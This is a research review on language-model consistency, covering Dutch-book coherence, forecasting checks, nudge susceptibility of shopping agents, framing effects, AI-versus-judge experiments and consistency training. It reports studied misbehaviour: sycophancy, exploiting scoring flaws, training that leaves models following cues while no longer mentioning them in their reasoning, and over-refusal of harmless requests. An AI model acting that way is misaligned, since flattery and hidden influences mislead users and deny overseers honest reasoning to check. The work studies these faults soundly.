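If a model answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a faithful paraphrase, one of the answers must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. The same reasoning works for different questions whose answers constrain each other. If Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, its chance of getting through the group stage must be at least 50%.

Such checks are useful for forecasts because the right answer may not be known for years. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and, in a separate session, gives no rain a probability of 0.5. Treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the forecast comes true. A bettor who sells both tickets at these prices collects 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the bettor pays back 1 and keeps 0.1 whether or not it rains. If the two probabilities added up to less than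 1, the bettor would profit by buying both tickets instead.

Bets that guarantee a profit in this way form a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent, meaning it fits some probability distribution, if and only if no Dutch book exists against it. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring language models by the size of the best Dutch book against them, since this score can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

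Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define the score as the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee with a total stake of 1:

$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the bettor's stake on that event, which is negative when the bettor sells. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The minimum picks out the worst outcome for the bettor, and the maximum picks out the bets that do best in that worst case. In the rain example, the bettor sells half a ticket of each kind and earns 0.05 whether or not it rains. This is half the earlier profit because the total stake is 1 instead of 2.

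Andrews and Sarkar also show that the score measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. A score of 0.05 means that moving each forecast by at most 0.05 can make them coherent, and that no smaller limit would be enough. Here, lowering 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.5 to 0.45 makes them coherent. Coherence is still a weak requirement, because probabilities of 0.99 for rain and 0.01 for no rain in a desert are coherent but inaccurate.

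### From chess engines to forecasters

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for mistakes in systems that are better than any human judge. It starts with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling rights does not change who is winning, so it should not change the engine's evaluation. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 200,000 positions, these changes to the board shifted the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

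The same researchers tested two OpenAI language models on 380 forecasting questions with 1,220 variants. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the total was off by more than 0.2 on 52.6% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Its violations exceeded the same threshold in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Randomness explained less than a fifth of the large violations on paraphrases.

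Fluri and colleagues also tried to make the forecasts more consistent by telling the model to write out the opposite question and answer both together. GPT-4's large negation errors fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Their legal tests used criminal records as well as written cases. GPT-3.5-turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 defendants, based on each defendant's original record and several altered versions. For 78 defendants (5%), it denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. The researchers suggest that such failures were rarer than in forecasting because a short list of facts leaves less room for variation than ordinary prose.

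In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to ten checks, scored partly by how much a bettor could profit from the forecasts. They compared these scores with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Scores on the checks of conditional forecasts correlated strongly with accuracy, so they are useful for ranking forecasters before the outcomes are known. However, the correlation does not show that making a forecaster more consistent would make it more accurate.

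Later work supports that caution. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast. Average violations fell by 15%, and those involving "A and B" fell by 75%, but violations on negation rose by 46%. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), moving a model's probabilities to nearby coherent values raised accuracy on statements and their negations from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on pairs of paraphrases from 50.0% to 46.8%. If two paraphrases get different probabilities, making them agree can move the better estimate toward the worse one.

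The measured violation also depends on how researchers obtain the probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two ways of reading them from Qwen3.8-27B. The violation on negation was 0.293 when the probabilities came from the model's scores for the first token of its answer and 0.122 when the model wrote out a number. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, had a violation of 0.064.

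Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about each of the 14 events these ranges can form, using a separate session for each event. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, though more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

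Even GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15, became less coherent when the researchers added irrelevant notes, such as a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some additions increased the profit roughly tenfold. Since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs, random variation was not the main cause. When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. The model could evidently keep its forecasts consistent when it saw the questions together, but people who ask about related events in separate conversations don't get this benefit. Listing every related question is also practical only for small sets, because the computation needed for coherence can grow very quickly with the number of events.

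Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder kind of link, the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Suppose a model estimates from a news source's past reports that the source has a 0.7 chance of being careful. The source then reports a claim, and the model gives the claim a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. The model's overall probability for the claim should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the model answers 0.6 when asked directly, at least one of its answers must be wrong.

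The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. When the prompt stated every number in a simple artificial case, all seven models gave nearly exact answers. The gaps were larger when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several connected parts.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish instability from lasting contradiction. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap. GLM's gap mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of it. Gemini's gap stayed away from zero on many questions, so asking again would not help. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, and direct answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with small gaps. This is partly arithmetic,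 since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be near the truth, but the gap still lets a user flag doubtful answers without knowing the correct ones.

### Average rates and worst cases

A flip rate is an average over the wordings chosen for the test, so a low rate does not guarantee consistency on the worst wording. If one in 1,000 wordings of a question reverses the answer, a test of ten random wordings will miss it 99% of the time.

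Fluri and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in a system that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact from each case without changing its meaning, the prediction rarely changed, and only when the system had been nearly undecided. They then used the system's internal weights to find the fact it relied on most in each of the same cases. When they paraphrased that fact instead, half of the "no violation" predictions flipped.

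Targeted search had a similar effect on Leela. Rotating or reflecting random positions changed the evaluation by more than 0.75 in 0.01% of cases. A program that repeatedly altered positions to increase the inconsistency raised this rate to 0.09%. But such a search can also miss failures, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

The gap between average and worst case matters most when users can try again. Suppose a loan adviser has a flip rate of 2%, and each new wording has an independent 2% chance of reversing a refusal. An applicant who tries 20 wordings then has a 33% chance of at least one approval.

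## Experiments given to both people and machines

Matched questions show that language models contradict themselves. To find out whether people would do better, researchers give people and models the same task. Much of this work uses nudges, such as pre-ticked boxes, which steer a choice by changing how the options are presented without removing any of them.

### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

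In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a game that earlier researchers had used to measure how nudges affect people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row a type of prize. The numbers in the cells are hidden, and some rows count for more than others. The player uncovers cells one at a time, losing points for each (usually 2), and then picks a basket. The score is the weighted sum of that basket's column, minus the points lost uncovering cells.

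In the default trials, the game offered one basket at the start, which the player could accept or decline. People chose that basket 51% of the time when the game made no offer and 88% of the time when it did. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the offer every time, and GPT-5 Mini accepted it 99% of the time. Accepting was a good strategy because the offered basket, the one with the most prizes before weighting, was usually a good choice. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points with a default, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179, so the scores alone would not have revealed the models' automatic acceptance.

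Suggestions were a harder test because the game picked the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35% of suggestions made at the start and 25% of those made after they had provisionally chosen another basket. Eight models accepted more of the early suggestions than people did. Many models accepted between 42% and 77% of the late suggestions, but o3 Mini, one of the eight, accepted only 7%. It was reasonable to pay some attention to the suggestion, since it came with a free look at one high-value cell, but most models used this information badly. In these trials, people scored between 171 and 174 points and most models scored between 137 and 166. Picking a basket at random would earn about 150.

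The game highlighted one row by charging 1 point to uncover a cell in it and 3 points to uncover any other cell. When the highlighted row was also the most valuable, 94% of people's first looks were in that row. When it wasn't, the figure fell to 57% for people but was 83% for GPT-4o, 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The lower charge was a real reason to look there, but these models gave it too much weight and the row's value too little.

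GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of these three nudges, so they were about as easy to steer as people. How easily they were steered also depended on how much reasoning they did before each move. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. With medium reasoning, it accepted defaults less often than people did, but the default trials then cost over 100 times as much to run. More reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed misleading highlights more often at the higher of its two settings. Asking models to think step by step, or showing them games that people had played, made little difference.

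In an interview with PsyPost (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*), Cherep pointed out that filters may be able to remove malicious instructions from a web page, but nudges are a normal part of any environment in which someone makes decisions. For example, a shop has to list its products in some order.

### Agents in an online shop

The game is artificial, so some of the same researchers moved to a copy of an online shop. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built software that edits a web page before it is read by an AI agent, a language model that can click, scroll and type. Each agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and had to put the better product in the cart. The researchers combined 50 pairs of similar products with ten short messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", and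 added the message to the first product, the second or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models, and 30 people made 50 choices each.

A message raised the chance that people would choose a product by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 30.7 for GPT-4o and 13.4 for GPT-5. The paper describes the models as more susceptible than people on every dimension measured, but its results for messages are more mixed. In this condition, messages had a larger effect on eight of the 17 models than on people, and a smaller effect on the other nine. Messages had much larger effects, such as 62.1 points for GPT-4o and 53.3 for GPT-5, when the two products had the same price and rating. The study did not test people in that condition, so it does not show whether their choices would have shifted as much.

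The models also responded strongly to customer ratings. A higher rating made most models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to select a product, but people only 5 points more likely, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers treat this as a bias, citing evidence that ratings often track quality poorly. However, an agent that knows nothing about its user's tastes has few better reasons to prefer one product. A shopper who always buys the higher-rated item is perfectly consistent but will show a huge effect of ratings, while people with varied tastes will show a small one. Some of the messages also carry information, and the most effective of them described the product as the top pick of the review site Wirecutter.

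Order is a cleaner test because a product's tab position is unrelated to its quality. Viewing a product first changed people's choices by 4 points, which is again indistinguishable from chance. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 88.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35.4 points. Most of the other models showed no significant order effect until the researchers equalised the ratings. With equal ratings, 13 of the 17 models showed one, usually in favour of the second product.

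When a sentence in the prompt said that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the added messages had almost no effect. When it said that the user valued expert recommendations highly, the agents almost always followed the messages and largely ignored price and ratings.

### Which biases models share with people

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models from 2022 to 2024 a set of 16 questions that psychologists had used to document human biases, and collected 100 answers per question from each model. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. Bini and colleagues call an answer rational if it fits expected utility theory (for preferences) or the laws of probability (for beliefs), and human-like if it repeats the usual human error.

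In one hypothetical scenario, the model receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In a second, it receives $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second.

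The table gives the share of human-like answers from the largest recent model in each family for eight of the 16 questions.

| Human tendency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling only when the outcomes appear as losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Weighing losses more heavily than equal gains | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
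| Becoming impatient only when a reward is close | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Judging "A and B" more likely than A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expecting luck to even out (the gambler's fallacy) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate | 0% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Overestimating one's own performance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The first four rows concern preferences and the last four concern beliefs. Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences and more rational answers about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to imitate human preferences, while more data and computing power help models with statistics. They did not test either explanation. Models may also have learned the correct answers to the probability puzzles from their training text, because the questions are famous. Memorization can't be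 the whole explanation, because the textbooks that cover these puzzles also discuss the gain–loss reversal, which three of the four models made every time.

Not all of these tendencies are inconsistencies. A dislike of unknown odds may simply be a preference. A reversal between the $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios is harder to defend, because the amounts at stake are identical.

The researchers then tried to correct the biases. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility theory raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. They also tested two longer prompts on the three questions about risk. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not help, and adding a summary of known human biases with an instruction to avoid them lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.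 In a forecasting task, giving the large models the general formula behind a series of numbers made their forecasts more biased, although the same information makes no difference to people.

*WildFrame*, a set of 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, is used to test how models interpret a text rather than what they choose. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) had GPT-4 add a clause of the opposite tone to each statement, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". Five people and 11 models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. The models tended to change their judgement on the same statements as people, with correlations of at least 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. People and all but one of the models shifted more when a positive clause followed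 a negative statement than when a negative clause followed a positive one.

Losing all one's friends is a new fact that a reader should take into account, so these shifts are not framing effects like those in the 1981 disease experiment. The correlations therefore show that models weigh mixed evidence somewhat as people do, but they provide little evidence about consistency. In a smaller, more relevant test in the same paper, another model reworded the added clauses without changing the facts, and the judgements stayed the same in only about 70% of cases.

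### Models and judges on the same cases

Law has produced the results most favourable to machines. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) traces to a real case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed or departed from precedent (earlier rulings on the same point).

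Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. If the judges were spread evenly across the versions, only seven or eight saw each one, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how much sympathy swayed them. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, and none worked.

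Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compares GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which someone gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in an accident, and the court has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The researchers varied the location of the accident, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule makes the answer depend on a definite fact, such as where the accident happened, while a standard requires the court to weigh several considerations. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every trial, while the judges did so 52% of the time. According to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

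If the judges were choosing between two jurisdictions, their score was about what random guessing would produce. That doesn't show they decided at random, because judges who always chose the law that gave the injured passenger more money would also be right about half the time if the correct answer favoured each side equally often. But *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on Posner's 2026 lecture, says that the judges' outcomes were inconsistent and that some judges made factual or legal errors.

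Posner and Saran doubt that following rules strictly makes a better judge. In a passage of *Judge AI* quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they call the judges' apparent weakness a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They add that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks professionals are better judges than students must conclude that they are better judges than the model too. In the lecture, Posner suggested that the model behaves this way because it was trained on published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and leave out much of what influenced the court.

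The comparison with students assumes that experience improves judgement on this kind of case, but the experiment can't show that it does. The argument for discretion is stronger when most judges would set aside a harsh rule in the same circumstances, because they are in effect following a better rule. It is weaker when the result depends on which judge hears the case, because the departures are then noise.

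### Clear rules and open questions

Many legal questions have less definite answers than the questions in these experiments. The University of Chicago Law School report mentions an appellate judge who asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) tested models on this kind of interpretation, which requires deciding how an ordinary speaker would apply the words of a legal text. It found that changing the form of the question could lead the same model to a very different conclusion.

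This does not contradict Posner and Saran's results. They changed the facts of a case to see which ones affected the decision, whereas *Not Ready for the Bench* kept the facts and changed the question. A model can ignore a defendant's charm even if the wording of a question about a trampoline affects its answer. The accident case also had a correct answer that the model could work out from the law, while the meaning of "landscaping" is open to argument.

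Model age can't explain the contrast either, because the same models appear on both sides. GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes case but accepted every default in the basket game. GPT-5 made no errors in the accident case, yet its advice in FrameBench-HPS often differed between the gain and loss wordings. The kind of cue matters. Legal texts contain many warnings to disregard sympathy, but a model's training probably includes few warnings about a basket that a game offers first. A default or a suggestion also looks much like an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions.

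Newer models have an advantage on problems they can solve by calculation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between simple gambles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, hardly reacted to the order of the options or to a change from gains to losses. Conversational models, which answer more directly, reacted to both, and more strongly than people did. The choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal player who always picks the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. The same split appeared between variants of open models with and without training for mathematical reasoning, so this training probably accounts for much of the difference. However, the experiment used only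 three basic pairs of gambles.

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found large framing effects even in reasoning models. In one scenario, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game chooses between a safe, a moderate and a risky tactic, all with the same average payoff. When the game was tied, the five models chose the safe tactic 88.8% of the time. When the team was 15 points behind, they chose the riskiest one 85.6% of the time. The reasoning model o3 shifted about as much as the others. The two versions are not really equivalent, since a team that far behind has good reason to gamble. But in a scenario about changing careers, the loss wording made the models more cautious, and the effect vanished when Payne replaced the stories with bare mathematics.

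The two studies' results are compatible if calculating the average payoffs protects a model from framing effects only when one option has a higher average. In the gambles used by Ge and colleagues, one option did, and a model that worked this out had a reason to choose it under any wording. Payne's options had equal averages, so the calculation favoured neither and the framing could determine the choice. The disease problem is also a tie, because both programmes save 200 people on average. Advice about a friend's startup is similar in practice, since no formula can determine how much risk a user should accept. Payne's data are consistent with this explanation, because models that calculated the averages were no less affected by the framing.

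### Whether models should share human framing effects

Lior and colleagues think the right response to framing depends on the task, whereas most researchers in this field treat a framing effect as a fault to remove. They suggest that human-like sensitivity may be useful in education or mental health, where encouraging language can motivate people, but that legal and regulatory work needs answers that don't depend on wording. Some social scientists also want human-like models because they now use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and a perfectly rational model would mispredict what the public will say. Bini and colleagues found that the models they tested were too human-like to give consistent financial advice and too good at probability to represent ordinary investors.

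Part of the disagreement disappears if one separates predicting a reaction from having it. A tutor needs to know that a student will take "you got 14 of 20 right" better than "you got 6 wrong", but should record the same mark either way. Likewise, a model could accurately predict human framing effects without being subject to them. It could predict that most people will choose Program A when a question mentions lives saved, and still give a health ministry the same advice whether the question mentions lives saved or deaths.

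Prompts offer little control over whether a model answers as people do or as a rational agent would. In the experiments by Bini and colleagues, telling models to answer as real-world retail investors lowered the share of rational answers to preference questions by 3.9 percentage points, and telling them to be rational raised it by 4.3. On this evidence, a user who asked the same model to predict the public's choice and then to recommend one would get much the same mixture of human-like and rational answers both times.

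Sympathy for a defendant is a harder case because people disagree about whether it should count. A model that ignores the defendant's circumstances is consistently wrong if the legal system is meant to allow for mercy, but it is behaving correctly if those circumstances are meant to have no effect on sentences. Cherep and colleagues propose that a model's response to a cue should match how useful the cue is. This works in a game where the researchers can calculate the value of each look at a cell, but in a courtroom someone must first decide how much a sympathetic history should affect the sentence.

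## Training experiments on consistency

In experiments by Bini and colleagues, telling models to be rational changed their answers very little. Other researchers have tried to make models more consistent by changing their weights. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's expressed opinions. If a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a multiple-choice question, many models become more likely to choose A, even if they answer correctly without the remark. This remark is a cue, a part of the input that should not matter but may sway the answer.

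Consistency training uses matched pairs of prompts: a clean prompt that contains only a question, and a cued prompt that adds a cue to the same question. Training adjusts the model's weights until it treats the cued prompt as it already treats the clean one. Nobody has to write correct answers, because the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt is the target.

### Matching answers and matching internal states

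Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of this idea. James Chua and others had introduced the older one, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The program gives the model the clean prompt and saves its answer, y. It then trains the model to produce y in response to the cued prompt x, by reducing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

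Here θ denotes the weights, and π is the probability the model assigns to answer y after prompt x. Suppose the model answers B to the clean prompt, but gives B a probability of only 0.4 when the user has suggested A. The loss is 0.92, and it falls to 0.11 if training raises the probability to 0.9. For a longer answer, the loss depends on the probability of every word, so the model has to reproduce the phrasing as well as the conclusion.

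Irpan and colleagues introduced the second version, activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal states instead. At each token, a language model carries a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. These numbers are called activations. ACT reduces the average squared distance between the activations on the two prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left[\,\left\| h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x_0) \right\|^2\right]$$

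Here h is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, x₀ is the clean prompt, and θ₀ denotes the original weights, which stay fixed. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. This shared ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but almost nothing if the cue comes last.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching the activations would help. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while it processed the cued prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying at just one middle layer raised the figure to 65%.

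They trained on questions where the user claims to prefer a wrong answer. They tested the models on different questions, taken from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer the user suggested, and how often it was right when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Agreed with wrong answer: before | After ACT | After BCT | Accuracy: before | After ACT | After BCT |
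|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% | 36.0% | 38.3% | 61.0% | 58.6% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% | 26.7% | 26.0% | 65.9% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% | 19.9% | 20.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% | 13.3% | 10.8% | 90.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Agreement fell by 10 to 15 percentage points in the Gemma models, with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only large commercial model in the experiment, had less room to improve. BCT lowered its agreement by 3.2 points, and ACT changed it by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. Some of the remaining agreement is ordinary error, because a model that doesn't know the answer may choose the user's option by chance.

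Using the model's own answers as targets made a large difference. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written for the same kind of question, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% and its agreement with wrong answers rose to 18.6%.

The researchers also used both methods to train models to refuse harmful requests wrapped in distracting text. BCT made the models much more resistant to these requests and ACT had a smaller effect, but BCT also made the models refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful.

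### Silence about a cue that still works

A BCT target is a response to a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. Suppose a model reads the cued prompt and writes that the user prefers A but the calculation gives B. The conclusion is correct, but the loss still penalises the remark about the user because it is not in the target. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the cue less influential or by making the model stop mentioning it.

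Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that BCT does both. They trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option that the user presents as someone else's. They then tested six kinds of cue on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. To measure silence about the cues, they looked at the questions where adding the cue had switched the model's answer to the cued option, and calculated the share of responses that mentioned the cue. BCT lowered this share substantially in both models, for the trained cue and for the average of the five others. Control models trained the same way, but only on clean prompts, mentioned the cues about as often as before, so the extra training alone did not cause the drop.

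This side effect matters because developers read a model's written reasoning to find out what influenced it. A model that follows a cue openly is easier to correct than one that follows it silently, even if the silent one follows it slightly less often. Written reasoning is already becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

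The remedy that Imran and colleagues propose is rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). It compares only how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue, and ignores everything else in the response. The program samples N responses to each prompt x and sets T to 1 for a response that chooses the cued option and 0 for any other. The share of responses that choose it is

$$p_x = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} T(x, y_i)$$

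With p_ref as the same share on the clean prompt, each response to the cued prompt earns the reward

$$r_{x,i} = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})\,(T(x,y_i) - p_x)$$

Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 40% of responses to the cued prompt and 5% of responses to the clean one. A response to the cued prompt that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets −0.35 × (−0.4) = 0.14. Reinforcement learning then makes responses that follow the cue rarer until the two rates are equal, when every reward is zero. If the model chose the cued option less often on the cued prompt than on the clean one, the signs would reverse and training would raise the rate.

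On the trained cue, BCT reduced switches toward the cued answer more than RMCT did. On the five other cues, both methods worked equally well on Llama, but only RMCT significantly reduced switching on average on GPT OSS. BCT made GPT OSS much worse on one of these cues, which presents a wrong answer as one the model has already given. RMCT did not significantly reduce how often the models mentioned any of the five new cues, and GPT OSS mentioned them more often on average. However, GPT OSS mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT, so a reward that depends only on the final answer can still affect the reasoning before it.

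Imran and colleagues sampled one response to each version of a question, so some of the switches they attribute to a cue are probably random variation. RMCT also takes a lot of compute. It needed only 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but it generated 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, for a total of 16,384.

### Models that start with a fault

Every method so far treats the model's behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard to copy. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their work on harmful requests they kept only the examples on which the model already behaved well. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied models that start out misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways their developers don't want. They created 108 such models by training open models to have one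 of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods in 602 runs.

To produce sycophancy, for example, they trained models on conversations in which a user gives the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the assistant confirms it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too. The table shows the average change in each fault, in percentage points, after ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each combination.

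| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misconduct learned from narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The same training that nearly removed one fault made another, sycophancy, worse. The evidence for this is stronger for ACT, which reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs. BCT reduced it in 7 of 20, which could be due to chance.

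Africa and Mani attribute the difference between this result and the earlier success on Gemma to the starting models. Ordinary models usually answer clean prompts without sycophancy, but theirs were already sycophantic, so the training targets often were too. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the clean prompt in their own example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

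They also suggest that consistency training weakens faults that take many forms and strengthens those that always take the same form. Their sycophantic models kept producing much the same validation and praise, while the models that exploited scoring flaws did so in many different ways. A small and a large model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for the exploits as for sycophancy.

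A control experiment supports part of this account. The researchers trained models on their own most probable answers, without any step that enforced agreement. This also tended to reduce scoring exploits, by 7.1 points on average, but barely changed sycophancy. Much of the reduction in exploits may therefore come from any training on the model's own text, while enforcing agreement seems to have made sycophancy worse.

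The risk appears to be greatest early in a model's development. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base versions of Llama, which had only learned to continue text, and fell by 0.2 points in versions that had already been trained on human feedback. Africa and Mani deliberately gave their models these faults, so the experiment shows that entrenchment can happen but not how often it does in ordinary development.

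### Correct cues lose influence too

The tests described so far use cues that point to a wrong answer, but users' suggestions are often right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether trained models still benefit from correct suggestions. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a fourth method, which matches the model's attention patterns (how much it draws on each earlier part of the text). The suggested answer was wrong for 80% of the training questions and always came before the question.

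One test used questions that the models got wrong without help, and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion more than half the time. Afterwards they followed both far less often. The drop was about as large for correct suggestions as for wrong ones, ranging from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger depending on the method and model.

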